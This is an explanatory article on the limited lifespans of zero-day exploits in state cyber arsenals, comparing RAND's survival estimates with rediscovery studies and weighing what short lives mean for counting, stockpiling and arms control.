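# Perishable zero-day exploits and the short life of cyber arsenals

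## How an exploit works and how it stops working

States break into foreign computers to spy, sabotage and prepare for war, and some keep a stock of tools for doing so. The tools that break into the best-defended systems rely on mistakes in other people's products, such as phones, firewalls and office programs. Once the maker fixes the mistake and the owner installs the fix, the tool stops working on that machine. The stock therefore shrinks even when nobody uses it, and its holder has to keep refilling it. Researchers disagree about how fast this happens, so it is unclear whether a count of a state's tools would still be useful a year later.

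A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. It can arise at any point from a product's design to its installation, according to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the reporting of such flaws. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Finding a flaw does not guarantee an exploit. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined the records of 207 exploits from an anonymous research group whose products governments use. In 14 percent of the entries, the group had shown that the flaw was usable and then stopped. In about half of these cases, some further condition had to hold first; in the rest, the group already had enough ways into the same code.

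A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the product's maker, so no patch (a correction to the code) exists. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. People also use the word for an exploit of such a flaw. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability, usually with a patch available, that remains exploitable on systems whose owners have not updated them.

Definitions of a zero-day differ slightly, and this affects the statistics. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, requires only that the vulnerability was previously unknown. Google's threat analysts count a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a patch was public. On that basis, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 for 2025, all of which now have patches. That figure excludes zero-days that sit unused in an agency's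 files and those whose victims never noticed.

An attacker often needs more than one exploit. A modern browser runs web pages in a confined compartment, so an attacker may need one flaw to get code running there, another to get out, and another to take control of the operating system. Exploits that must all work in sequence form an exploit chain. Charrier and colleagues report several chains from 2025 that used three or more vulnerabilities. Chains are fragile because every link must keep working. If each of three links has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, and the chances are independent, the chain has about a 73 percent chance. The holder can sometimes repair a broken chain by replacing the lost link, which Ablon and Bogart say may be trivial or difficult.

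### From release to patch

In an invented example, a company sells a gateway, the device that lets an office's staff reach the internal network from home. A programmer leaves out a check on the login message in one software release, creating a vulnerability that nobody knows about. Two years later, a researcher at a government contractor reads that part of the code, notices the omission and suspects that an outsider could get in without a password. From then on, the contractor holds a zero-day.

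The researcher starts with a proof of concept, a demonstration on one version in the laboratory, and then builds an exploit that works reliably on every version the customer is likely to encounter. In Ablon and Bogart's records, the median time from a usable flaw to a fully working exploit was 22 days, ranging from 1 day to 955. Some developers test each combination of version and settings about a thousand times because they cannot rehearse on the real target. If an intelligence agency wants the exploit, the contractor sells or leases it to them. One development group told the RAND researchers that about half of its exploits went unused.

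In the fourth year, the agency uses the exploit to enter a foreign ministry's gateway, and nobody notices. In the sixth year, a researcher at a security firm, who knows nothing about the agency, finds the same omission and reports it to the company. This is called rediscovery, or collision. The company writes and tests a patch, and the zero-day becomes an n-day when the company publishes the patch with a notice describing the flaw. Some offices install the patch within a week, others take months, and a few never install it. The agency's exploit keeps working on each system until the patch is installed, a delay called patch lag.

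Four years passed here between private discovery and public disclosure, well short of the 6.9-year average that Ablon and Bogart estimated. The order of events can also vary. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) uses an older model in which a flaw goes through birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death, where "scripting" means exploitation by attackers. That order fits criminals who exploit published flaws, but a state with a zero-day exploits it before disclosure and hopes that disclosure never comes.

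### Entry, payload and access

The exploit in this story only opened the gateway. The agency needed other code, called the payload, to copy the ministry's files or wipe its disks. Ablon and Bogart also describe an implant, a program that keeps the access an exploit has provided and delivers the intended effect. Hall and Rowe add the means of carrying these parts to the target, such as an email attachment or a removable drive. The parts can have very different life spans. A payload for copying files remains useful after a patch has closed the original way in, if its owner finds another.

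An attacker's access can also outlast the exploit that provided it. In September 2025 Cisco published fixes for two vulnerabilities that an espionage group had used to break into Cisco firewalls. The fixes blocked new break-ins by the same route, but the following April Cisco warned that the group had a previously unknown way of staying on a device even after it was upgraded to the fixed software. CyberScoop reported that continuous network monitoring had detected suspicious connections involving one US federal agency's device, and that all civilian agencies then had to audit their Cisco firewalls and hand over memory snapshots.

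An attacker does not always need a zero-day. Hall (2017), in *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, lists unpatched systems, deceptive emails, password guessing and insiders among the other ways in. A state that lost all its zero-days would still get into many networks, though probably fewer of the well-defended ones.

### How the holder loses an exploit

Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, names four ways in which defenders end a zero-day. They catch an attacker using it, find it by testing, come across it while revising the code, or remove it in a revision without ever noticing it. From the holder's side there are more, since leaks, new defences and changes at the target can all make an exploit worthless too. Ablon and Bogart's records give some idea of the mixture:

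| Status of the exploit in March 2016 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaw publicly unknown, product still maintained | 66 |
| Flaw publicly unknown, maker no longer issues updates | 13 |
| Outsiders found the flaw, and an advisory or patch followed | 69 |
| Outsiders discussed the flaw in public without an advisory or patch | 6 |
| The group disclosed the flaw itself | 8 |
| A code revision removed the flaw from current versions | 21 |
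| Uncertain after a search | 24 |

In the invented case, the holder loses the exploit because someone else rediscovers the flaw. The finder may be a researcher seeking a reward, the maker's own testers or another state. If a public advisory follows, an attentive holder will probably see it, but matching it to the exploit takes some skill. Ablon and Bogart came across a flaw that the public database listed as a way to crash a system, although the group had been using it to gain higher privileges. Makers also fix some flaws without announcing them. If a rival state finds the flaw and tells nobody, the holder sees no sign of it, because the exploit still works in most places even though the rival may have protected its own systems.

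Using an exploit can expose it, but Hall and Rowe list several steps that must follow before it stops working. The victim must recognise the attack, and someone must work out from the traces which flaw the attacker used. The maker then has to write, test and distribute a patch, and users have to install it. An attack that halts a whole system starts this sequence quickly, while quiet espionage may not start it for years. Hall and Rowe therefore distinguish two terms that other writers treat as the same. The victim's patch disables a "single-use" weapon after the first attack, while a "perishable" weapon gradually becomes ineffective even if it is not used. The attacker may learn of the loss when access fails or a security firm publishes a report. A defender who has spotted the intrusion can also say nothing and watch while the attacker keeps using the compromised tool.

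Leaks come from insiders, thieves and careless trading partners. One research team told Ablon and Bogart of brokers who had resold its exploits to several parties. If a thief publishes stolen code, the holder finds out the same day and may lose a whole collection at once, but the holder may never learn of the theft if the thief keeps the code for private use.

Routine changes to the code are the least visible cause. The maker's programmers rewrite a function to make it faster or tidier, and the flaw disappears without anyone having known of it. No advisory appears, so the holder finds out only by trying the exploit on the new version. Lohn estimated how often this could happen by comparing successive releases of open-source software. The share of the code that has changed after *n* further releases roughly follows

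P = A(1 − e^(−λn)),

where A is the share that will ever change and λ sets the pace. For the C++ code of the Firefox browser, counted line by line, A is 0.777 and λ is 0.0369, which gives about 24 percent after ten releases. If an edit anywhere in a file counts as a change to the whole file, the values are 0.869 and 0.302, and the result is about 83 percent. Lohn treats these as bounds. A well-hidden flaw goes only when someone alters its own line, whereas a crude one, such as a password written into the code, might catch the eye of anyone working on the file. Editing a file is of course no guarantee of noticing what is wrong with it, so the upper figure is generous. The curve also flattens with time, which means that a flaw that has come through many releases is less likely to go in the next one. In glibc, a programming library inside a great many routers and other devices, lines changed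 at only about 1 percent per release, and a serious flaw from November 2008 came to light in February 2016.

It is unclear how often code revision disables exploits in practice. The vulnerability researchers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said that most of their exploits stopped working because of it, and fewer because of rediscovery. None thought they had lost an exploit through a customer's operation or a leak. Yet the table lists 75 flaws that outsiders made public and only 21 that code revision removed. The interviews and the table do not strictly conflict, because an advisory shows that somebody found the flaw but seldom shows how, and the finder may have been a programmer revising the code. But the interviews are weak evidence about the effect of use, because developers do not learn when, how or whether customers deploy the exploits they buy.

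A mitigation is a defence that the maker of an operating system, browser or chip builds in to block a whole exploitation technique. It can disable many exploits at once without fixing the vulnerabilities they use. Makers usually announce these changes, so holders of exploits have warning, but they still have to test each exploit to learn whether it works or needs a new link in the exploit chain.

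The target's owner can also accidentally make an exploit useless for a planned operation. If the ministry buys a different brand of gateway or switches off the feature that contained the flaw, the exploit works only elsewhere. The agency would discover this only by continuing to observe the target. By contrast, the 13 exploits in the second row of the table work against products that will never receive a patch, for as long as anyone runs them.

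Lastly, the holder may give the flaw up on purpose. The U.S. Government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose or keep the vulnerabilities it discovers, and according to its charter, disclosure is clearly in the national interest in the vast majority of cases. Deliberate disclosure is the only loss the holder is certain to notice. Most of the others leave room for doubt, as the last row of the table shows. Three analysts spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching databases and mailing lists for signs that others had found it, and still could not settle the status of 24. In most cases, they did not have permission to test the exploit directly by running it against the latest version of the product.

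### Why an exploit is unlike a missile

A software company can make a stolen exploit harmless by issuing a patch, which a manufacturer can't do for a stolen missile. Journalists and officials nonetheless often describe exploits as missiles. Motherboard objected to the comparison in 2017, after the New York Times had likened exploits apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to missiles that the Air Force had lost. Before the thieves published the code, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch.

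An adversary who learns of a vulnerability can have it fixed. Once the maker ships the fix, the exploit stops working against every updated system, no matter who holds a copy. By contrast, a stored missile's propellant and electronics deteriorate over years or decades, and its owner can inspect it and replace parts. The missile can still fly even if an adversary learns its design and location and responds by building interceptors or moving the likely targets.

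Exploit code is text, so a state can give it to an ally and still have it, and ten copies are worth no more than one. Running an exploit doesn't directly use it up, but if the victim works out what happened, the holder may lose it against all its targets at once, whereas firing a missile uses up only that missile. A state can also test a missile over the sea in public and gain confidence in the rest. Hall and Rowe point out that testing a secret cyberweapon may give the enemy the clue needed to close the flaw, so its owner has to accept more doubt about whether it will work when needed.

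The difference between exploits and other weapons is sometimes one of degree. A technique for jamming radar, for example, loses much of its value once the other side's engineers have studied it. Disclosing an exploit disarms it only if someone acts on the information, and Ablon and Bogart note that industrial control systems often have to run old software for longer than their owners would like.

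## The view that cyber arsenals are too short-lived to count

Some scholars think exploits come and go too quickly for anyone to count usefully. Their case relies on an idea that Max Smeets, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, has developed furthest. In *A Matter of Time* (2018), Smeets calls cyberweapons "transitory" because they can cause harm only for a limited time, and argues that this makes them different from other weapons in both degree and kind.

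The difference in degree is presumably speed, since every weapon eventually becomes obsolete. The difference in kind seems to be that, in Hall's summary of the argument, using a cyberweapon against one target makes it less effective against others. Bombs do not have this weakness. In Hall's account, Smeets accepts that states can stockpile cyberweapons and may have time to reuse them before a patch arrives, so he does not go as far as the writers who call them single-use.

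A state can judge a rival's strength by counting its warheads or pounds of poison gas. In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), Borghard and Lonergan, then research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, asked how anyone could count virtual weapons that cannot be destroyed and that their owner could regenerate continuously. Many of these weapons also work against only one system, so even an accurate total would be a poor measure of strength. Borghard and Lonergan warned that an agreement could be out of date almost as soon as it was signed.

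Borghard and Lonergan worry about exploits being replaced, and Smeets about their expiring. If exploits keep expiring while new ones arrive, a list of an arsenal's contents will include some that no longer work and omit some of the new ones. EUNPDC's *Cyber Disarmament* (2026), a paper from a European network of arms control researchers, also found that arms control has struggled in this field. It gives more attention to disclosing vulnerabilities, which shortens the time in which anyone can exploit them.

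### Why some cyberweapons last longer than others

Smeets builds on a model by the security writer Bruce Schneier and, according to Hall, marks six dates in the life of a cyberweapon: when the flaw enters the code, when someone discovers it, when an attacker exploits it, when the software's maker becomes aware of it, when the public learns of it, and when the maker releases a patch. The dates need not fall in that order. The weapon can work at any time between the flaw's appearance and the patch, and anything that lengthens or shortens one of the intervals changes the weapon's useful life.

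Smeets then develops six propositions about why some cyberweapons are more transitory than others. They cover three technical features (the vulnerability, the attacker's access and the payload) and the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

The type of vulnerability matters partly because makers fix some products faster than others. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) gives an average fix time of just over a month for medium-severity flaws in web applications and 150 days for flaws in industrial control systems.

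Access may depend on one password or one device with a weak setting. *Five good reasons for NATO’s pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022) contrasts this with physical targets. An observer can often see from a distance that an enemy has added a layer of concrete to a command bunker, but an attacker may learn that a password has changed only when the operation fails.

The payload affects how soon the victim notices an attack, and attackers can disguise even physical damage. Stuxnet, a sabotage program allegedly run by Israel and the United States, destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in a pattern that looked random. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets recalled that many of the Iranian scientists attributed the failures to mistakes, and that some lost their jobs over them.

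Attackers can prolong an exploit's life by using it sparingly. The National Interest article *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, based on Smeets's research, notes that a state may attack only a few valuable targets even when an exploit would work against many. The NSA built a tool, FOXACID, to match exploits to targets automatically. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, adapted from a book by Smeets, quotes Schneier's description of the tool. He says the agency saves its most valuable exploits for the most important targets and uses less valuable ones against skilled defenders, who are more likely to catch them. The essay adds that a buyer has less control than a developer. A seller may have supplied the same code to other customers who use it carelessly. Of the 14 exploits that the CIA held for Apple's iOS at the time of a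 large leak, four had been bought.

If these propositions are right, the same exploit could last for years if one agency held it and for weeks if another did. Lifetimes would then vary so widely that a rival who knew the average would still know little about how long a particular exploit would last.

### The arithmetic of turnover

How fast a list goes out of date is a question of numbers. Suppose that a state acquires *a* exploits a year, and that every exploit in its stock has the same chance of failing in the next month, whatever its age. If the mean life is *L* years, a stock of *S* exploits loses S/L of them a year. The stock grows while acquisitions exceed losses and shrinks when losses exceed acquisitions, so it settles at the point where S/L equals *a*, which means that

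S = a × L.

If the state writes down everything it holds on a given day, the share of that list that has expired after *t* years is

1 − e^(−t/L).

With 20 acquisitions a year, the results for three values of *L* are:

| Mean life | Steady stock | List expired after 6 months | After 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 1.4 years (a half-life of 12 months) | 29 | 29% | 50% | 97% |
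| 6.9 years | 138 | 7% | 13% | 52% |

If exploits last one year on average, the sceptics about counting look right, because nearly four in ten entries on a list would be worthless within six months. If they last 6.9 years, as Ablon and Bogart estimated, the list would still be mostly accurate a year later, but it would lack the exploits acquired since. In an arsenal of constant size, these new exploits make up the same share of the current stock as the expired entries do of the old list.

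Rapid turnover makes a list of exploits outdated, but it does not by itself make a count of them wrong. An arsenal that gains and loses 20 exploits a year stays the same size, even if hardly any of the original ones survive. Its size changes when the state starts to acquire exploits at a different rate, and the proportional change is faster when exploits are short-lived. If the state doubles its acquisitions, its stock grows by 63 percent in the first year when *L* is one year, but by only 13 percent when *L* is 6.9.

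The constant loss rate is a simplification, though it fits the one large set of records fairly well. According to the CFR essay, about a quarter of the exploits in RAND's study fail within 18 months, and another quarter survive for more than nine and a half years. With a constant rate and a mean life of 6.9 years, the first quarter would fail within about 2.0 years and the last quarter would survive past 9.6, so the exploits in the study failed somewhat more often early on. The formula works less well when many exploits fail together, as they may after a leak or a new mitigation. It also applies the same rate to exploits in use and exploits in storage.

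A bigger difficulty is that the case for transitoriness does not supply a value for *L*, since an exploit that lasts ten years is also transitory. In *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Healey (2016), a scholar at Columbia University, estimated that the government had kept dozens of zero-days a year before 2014, when the White House tightened the rules, and single digits a year afterwards. Healey thought the stock was probably in the dozens and found it hard to get the figure much above 50 or 60. This figure left out flaws in battlefield systems and in foreign products such as Chinese firewalls.

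Healey had reasonable evidence for the number of zero-days kept each year. For the later period, the evidence included press reports that agencies had kept about two of some 100 flaws that the White House reviewed in one year. For the earlier period, Healey relied mainly on a leaked NSA budget line of $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities and the agency's statement that it disclosed 91 percent of those it reviewed. The size of the stock also depends on how long zero-days last, and Healey assumed a half-life of about 12 months for unused ones without citing a study. With that half-life, acquiring two dozen a year for 15 years would leave about 35 in stock, before any losses through use. With a mean life of 6.9 years, it would leave about 147. The assumed life alone can therefore account for much of the disagreement between estimates of a small arsenal and a large one.

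Hall reports that Smeets gives an average of 312 days between the exploitation of a vulnerability and its patch. The number appears to come from a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitras, who looked for traces of zero-day attacks in data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited before disclosure. They measured from an attack, so the figure leaves out the time an exploit spent in storage beforehand. It also leaves out any attack that nobody found. The mean life in the formula runs from acquisition, so 312 days is not an estimate of it.

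Buyers also have trouble estimating how long exploits will last. RAND researchers modelled the cost, development time and working life of cyber weapons for a US Marine Corps purchasing programme, and reported problems with the number and quality of public sources on zero-day lifespans. It is just as hard for outsiders to establish how quickly governments acquire exploits. The U.S. Government has said that it disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, but it did not say how many it had kept, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

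### What short lives would mean for states

Smeets concludes that the transitory nature of cyberweapons benefits great powers. The likely reason is that a state with short-lived exploits needs a steady supply more than a large store. To keep 20 working exploits, it must find or buy 20 a year if they last one year on average, but only about three a year if they last 6.9 years. Small states could manage three a year more easily than 20, so the great powers' advantage also depends on *L*.

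Recent market conditions favour large buyers. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that zero-day exploitation was becoming harder and more expensive, and that China's domestic supply of cyber talent and tools was far larger than America's. The Atlantic Council, which published the report, adds that China prolongs the life of an exploit by putting more resources into it and continuing to use it as an n-day. A rich state may therefore lengthen the life of its exploits as well as buy more of them.

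Short lives also change how a state pays for its arsenal. For a weapon such as a tank, production usually costs more than research and development, and a hundred tanks are stronger than one. For cyber weapons, research and development is almost the whole cost, according to CIRSD's *The Invisible Costs of Cyber Weapons*, a reprint of a reply to Smeets by Herb Lin of Stanford University. A government cannot rely on one large purchase for decades. At $1 million per exploit, a price Healey assumed for critical flaws, maintaining an arsenal of 20 would cost $20 million a year if exploits lasted one year on average, and about $3 million a year if they lasted 6.9. Supply may not match this steady demand, since DeSombre Bernsen describes "feast-or-famine" contract cycles among the firms that develop exploits.

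Cooperation between allies also becomes harder. A state that shares an exploit may lose the benefit of its own copy as soon as the ally is caught using the code. The National Interest article calls exploits rivalrous goods because one owner's use reduces their value to the other. In a *Security Studies* article on the transfer of cyber arms, Smeets (2022) argues that states have more reason to share expertise, infrastructure and organisational skills, because sharing these does not make the giver's own arsenal less effective. For instance, a state can teach an ally's analysts to find flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of automatically generated input to see what breaks.

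NATO's practice is consistent with this. A member offers the alliance an effect, such as disabling an air defence system for an hour, without revealing how it would produce it. *Five good reasons* notes that NATO coordinates its members' offensive cyber capabilities even less than their nuclear weapons. Allies who hold exploits for the same flaw may want to use them on different targets, and they cannot resolve that conflict without telling each other what they have. But the secrecy isn't good evidence that exploits are short-lived, because members seem to guard ordinary tools as closely as delicate ones. The same article suggests that the habits of the intelligence services may be partly responsible for the secrecy.

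Finally, Smeets suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may explain why states use them less than espionage tools, which are less likely to alert the victim. An attack can also close a route that the attacker's own spies were using. But in the podcast interview, Smeets also attributes this restraint to limits on military cyber commands. In countries such as Germany and the Netherlands, these commands need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime, and many have struggled to recruit and train staff as a result. A short life could also tempt a state to use an exploit before losing it, so restraint alone is weak evidence of how long exploits last.

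### Whether a state can replace the broken part

Critics object that this view is based on one component rather than the whole weapon. Baiardi and Sammartino, in *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems*, divide a cyberweapon into modules that spread it, keep it on the target, do the damage and communicate with the attacker. The attacker communicates through an attack infrastructure, usually a network of hijacked computers, and can use it to send new modules to copies already in place, including modules that exploit a different vulnerability. They argue that the weapon as a whole may be highly robust even though each version is fragile. Defenders need days or weeks to produce and install a patch, and the attacker may have a new version ready sooner.

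Their main example is Emotet, a criminal program that appeared in 2014 to steal banking details. Its operators turned it into a delivery service for other criminals' malware and released three main variants. Police forces took down its infrastructure in January 2021, but it later returned for a time. States also adapt their tools. Stuxnet's makers reportedly updated it in secret several times, according to Route Fifty's *Cyber weapons* (2015), and the NSA designed FOXACID so that its operators could replace exploits once they were discovered.

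Smeets himself has warned against exaggerating the importance of zero-days. In the 2022 essay on building a cyber force, he ranks people as the most important element. He also quotes Rob Joyce, who said when he headed the NSA's hacking unit that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. When Russian hackers blacked out part of Ukraine in December 2016, they used a known flaw in Siemens protective relays.

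These points show that losing one exploit need not disarm a state, but they are weaker evidence that its arsenal is durable, because the state still needs a source of replacements. Baiardi and Sammartino concede that development takes much longer when the attacker has no exploit on hand. A state that wants quick replacements must therefore keep spares, and the spares expire too. With a mean life of one year, a single exploit has a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. If the state holds three that would each do the same job, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one still works after a year is 75 percent. After two years it is 35 percent. Spares give the state more time, but it still has to keep finding new exploits, and the number it holds on a given day is weak evidence of whether it can.

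Smeets says that after an operation fails, attackers generally also abandon the infrastructure that controlled it, such as domain names and servers, but keep their training ranges and databases of possible targets. Updates don't reach some targets. Baiardi and Sammartino treat Stuxnet as unusual because the computers it attacked were offline, but a state may well want to attack other isolated systems.

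Emotet is also an imperfect guide to what a state can do. Its operators could make money from whichever victims had poor defences, while a military planner may need one particular system to fail at a set hour. Hall and Rowe argue that military operations cannot depend on the negligence that criminals exploit. They see a use for redundancy, and compare a weapon with several methods of attack to an aircraft with several engines. But they expect a dramatic attack to prompt an investigation that soon leads to a fix, both for the original target and for others with the same flaw.

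New code cannot restore surprise either. Smeets points out that when Stuxnet was active, few people knew that a computer program could wreck centrifuges. If Iranian centrifuges began to fail in the same way today, their operators would immediately suspect a cyberattack, even if the attacker had replaced every exploit.

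## The view that exploits last long enough to stockpile

If stored exploits fail slowly, a state can build up a reserve and expect most of it to work next year. The main evidence that they fail slowly comes from Ablon and Bogart, whose records end in March 2016. The other public figures on rediscovery and government holdings end in 2023 or earlier. All of this data predates the discovery of software flaws in large numbers by AI systems, which could make rediscovery more common.

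### How RAND measured an exploit's life

Earlier researchers relied on models, expert opinion or already reported bugs. Ablon and Bogart instead obtained the 2002 to 2016 records of a private group they call BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, so Ablon and Bogart treat its 207 exploits as a stand-in for a capable state's arsenal. The exploits targeted products from 64 vendors, most often Microsoft (55) and Linux (39). The data omit another 20 to 30 mostly recent exploits because of current operations. An exploit in current use presumably still works, so the omission probably makes the group's exploits look slightly shorter-lived than they were.

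The analysts tried to date each exploit's birth, when the group found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and its death, when an outsider made the flaw public. They had enough information to analyse 127 exploits, of which 63 had died by March 2016.

The 64 survivors rule out a simple average. Averaging only the dead exploits would leave out many of the longest-lived ones, and treating the survivors as if they had died on the last day of the study would also give too low a figure. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Ablon and Bogart borrowed their standard solution, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, in which the probability of surviving to age *t* is

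S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The estimated chance that an exploit survives past age *t* is the product of one factor, (n − d)/n, for each age up to *t* at which any exploit died. Here d is the number that died at that age and n is the number still under observation just before. Suppose one of ten exploits dies at one year, two others are so new that the study ends before they reach two years, and another dies at two years. The factors are 9/10 and 6/7, which gives a 77 percent chance of surviving past two years. The two new exploits count in the first factor but not the second, because they were no longer under observation at two years.

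On this estimate, a quarter of the exploits had died by 1.51 years, half by 5.07 years and three quarters by 9.53 years. The curve never reached zero, so Ablon and Bogart could not calculate a mean from it. They fitted a second curve with a constant death rate, which the steady-stock formula also assumes. With a constant rate, the estimated mean is the total observation time for all the exploits divided by the number of deaths. A mean of 6.9 years with 63 deaths therefore implies a total of about 435 years.

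The 95 percent confidence interval for the average lifespan runs from 5.39 to 8.84 years. The study's summary describes this as the likely lifespan of any given exploit, but individual exploits vary far more, as the quartiles show.

The mean also depends on which exploits they counted. They left out the 21 flaws that code revision had removed, although exploits for them also stop working on up-to-date systems. If each of the 21 had lasted 3.4 years, the average time under observation for the other 127, counting them as deaths would reduce the mean to about 6.0 years. Also counting the 13 flaws in abandoned products as survivors would raise it to about 6.6. None of these choices brings the mean close to the one-year half-life that Healey assumed.

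Ablon and Bogart found no feature that a state could use to reliably predict which of its exploits will last. Exploits for open-source and closed-source software had similar life expectancies, 6.5 and 6.9 years. Those for Linux seemed to outlast those for Windows, at 8.6 years against 6.4, but with so few records, the gap could easily be due to chance. Code revision removed two of the nine exploits that the group had bought from outsiders, and the other seven became public at an average age of 1.4 years. That sample is small, though, and the records do not show when the sellers first found the flaws.

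### What a long life allows a state to do

If exploits last for years, a state needs few spares. Ablon and Bogart suggest that a handful of backups for each product may be enough. They still advise planners to rely on a particular exploit only in the short term, and to plan further ahead only if any exploit for the product will do. With this advice they concede part of Smeets's argument, because nobody can tell in advance which exploits will die early.

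Replacement can be quick once someone has found another flaw. Across 159 cases, the group took a median of 22 days to build an exploit, and it finished 71 percent within a month. But those times exclude the search for a usable flaw, which people in the business said generally takes longer than exploiting one. The median is therefore a good guide to how fast a state could exploit a flaw it had set aside, but it understates the time needed to replace a lost exploit from scratch.

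Some sellers do not want their exploits to last long. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its exploits to stop working after 18 months because of code changes, so that it could sell new ones. In its experience, customers were happy with exploits that lasted 12 months.

Exploits can last even longer when machines keep running old versions of software. Exploits for the 21 flaws that code revision removed still work on machines running the earlier code. In 2012 the security firm Rapid7 examined old code for Universal Plug and Play, a system that lets devices on a network find each other. Programmers had revised the code in 2010, but many LinkSys routers around the world still ran the vulnerable version.

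A flaw can also become more useful with age. BUSBY found one in the 32-bit version of a system, where nobody could exploit it. It became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out, and it lasted more than five years before it was patched. In another case, Microsoft patched a flaw in its own product, but the flaw remained open and publicly unknown in another company's product that reused the code. Many exploit developers therefore keep a record of flaws they cannot yet use and check them again after new releases. Rechecking can add to a state's stock without any new discoveries, and a count of working exploits would miss the flaws that are not yet usable.

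### Two measures of rediscovery

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how much of a stock outsiders would expose in a given period. They imagined an owner who adds new exploits, checks the whole stock at regular intervals and throws out those that have become public. The collision rate, the median share thrown out at each check, was 0.87 percent for checks every 90 days, 5.76 percent for yearly checks and 40 percent for a single check after 14 years.

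The yearly figure looks too low given the life expectancy. With a mean life of 6.9 years, about 13 percent of exploits should die each year, and the quartiles show even faster losses early on. At least part of the gap arises because the yearly figure is a median, which gives little weight to years of heavy losses, and losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The stock also included flaws already removed by code revision and flaws of uncertain status, which the life expectancy left out. For an owner who wants to know how much of a stock will last several years, 13 percent is probably the better guide.

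Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery in public records. Among flaws reported to four open-source projects, they counted those that at least two parties had reported independently. They used only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, an encryption library, where they also included medium ones.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rediscovery rate |
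|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Second finders usually came quickly. Within three months, they had found 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws, compared with less than 1 percent of those in BUSBY's records. Herr and colleagues accept that the studies were designed to answer different questions, but they think the RAND rate is too low.

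### Why the studies differ

The two samples contain different kinds of flaws. The public records include only flaws that someone reported, which favours those that are easy to find and excludes any that only a spy agency ever finds. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws for their use in operations and may have searched in places that bug hunters neglect. Search methods matter as well. Herr and colleagues say that rediscovery often involves similar or identical tools, while some exploit developers take pride in never using automated ones.

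The products also differ. Browsers and phones attract many bug hunters, partly because their makers pay rewards for reports, whereas BUSBY's 207 exploits covered a much wider range of software. This difference in attention seems a likelier cause of the gap than closed source code, which is unlikely to explain it alone. About 60 percent of BUSBY's exploits attacked closed-source software, but exploits against open-source software in the same records lasted about as long.

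Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only between the first report and the public patch, because people have little reason to report a flaw that everyone knows about. Someone connected with OpenSSL told them that this period could be as short as seven days. Their rediscovery rates level off after a few months, but this does not prove that the risk has passed, because patching ends the observation. A flaw in a state's stockpile has no patch date, and others can keep finding it for years. One also cannot extrapolate from the early pace. About 6.9 percent of the Chrome flaws had a second finder within a month, and at that pace more than half would have one within a year, but BUSBY's exploits became public far more slowly.

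The results also depend on what counts as a duplicate. The first version of *Taking Stock* relied on labels in Chrome's bug database. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged that Google's automated testing system had generated many of these duplicates and that others were repeat reports from one person. In July 2017, Herr, Ablon and colleagues presented slides that put Chrome's duplicate rate at 6.2 percent. In October, after a manual check of more records, the rate was 10.8 percent. Firefox's fell from 17.1 to 14.0 percent. The final count still includes cases in which Google's testing system and an outsider found the same flaw. Including them is reasonable for measuring how easy flaws are to find, but less so for measuring how often an enemy finds them.

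Records can also miss rediscoveries. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL credited only the Google researcher, so one of the best-known cases of rediscovery is missing from the count.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a later study of Chromium (the open-source code behind Chrome) and Firefox, suggests how both sets of results could be right. It found that many more people reported flaws in finished releases than in development versions. Rediscovery rates differed much less, which suggests that the flaws in finished releases were harder to find, probably because testers had removed the easy ones during development. If so, bug hunters soon find the easy flaws, often more than once, while the harder ones can last for years. BUSBY's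 exploits show a similar pattern: many died early, but some survived much longer.

Neither study can detect a rival state that finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Ablon and Bogart use public discoveries as a stand-in for a rival's and call this a weak assumption. Two agencies' discoveries might overlap more than an agency's and the public's do, because the agencies want similar things and use similar techniques. They might also overlap less, because each agency stops searching a product once it has a few ways in. Herr and colleagues offer limited evidence that others had already discovered and used one of five serious flaws in a leak of apparent NSA tools. That would be a rate of 20 percent, but they warn that nobody knows how well the five represent the agency's stock.

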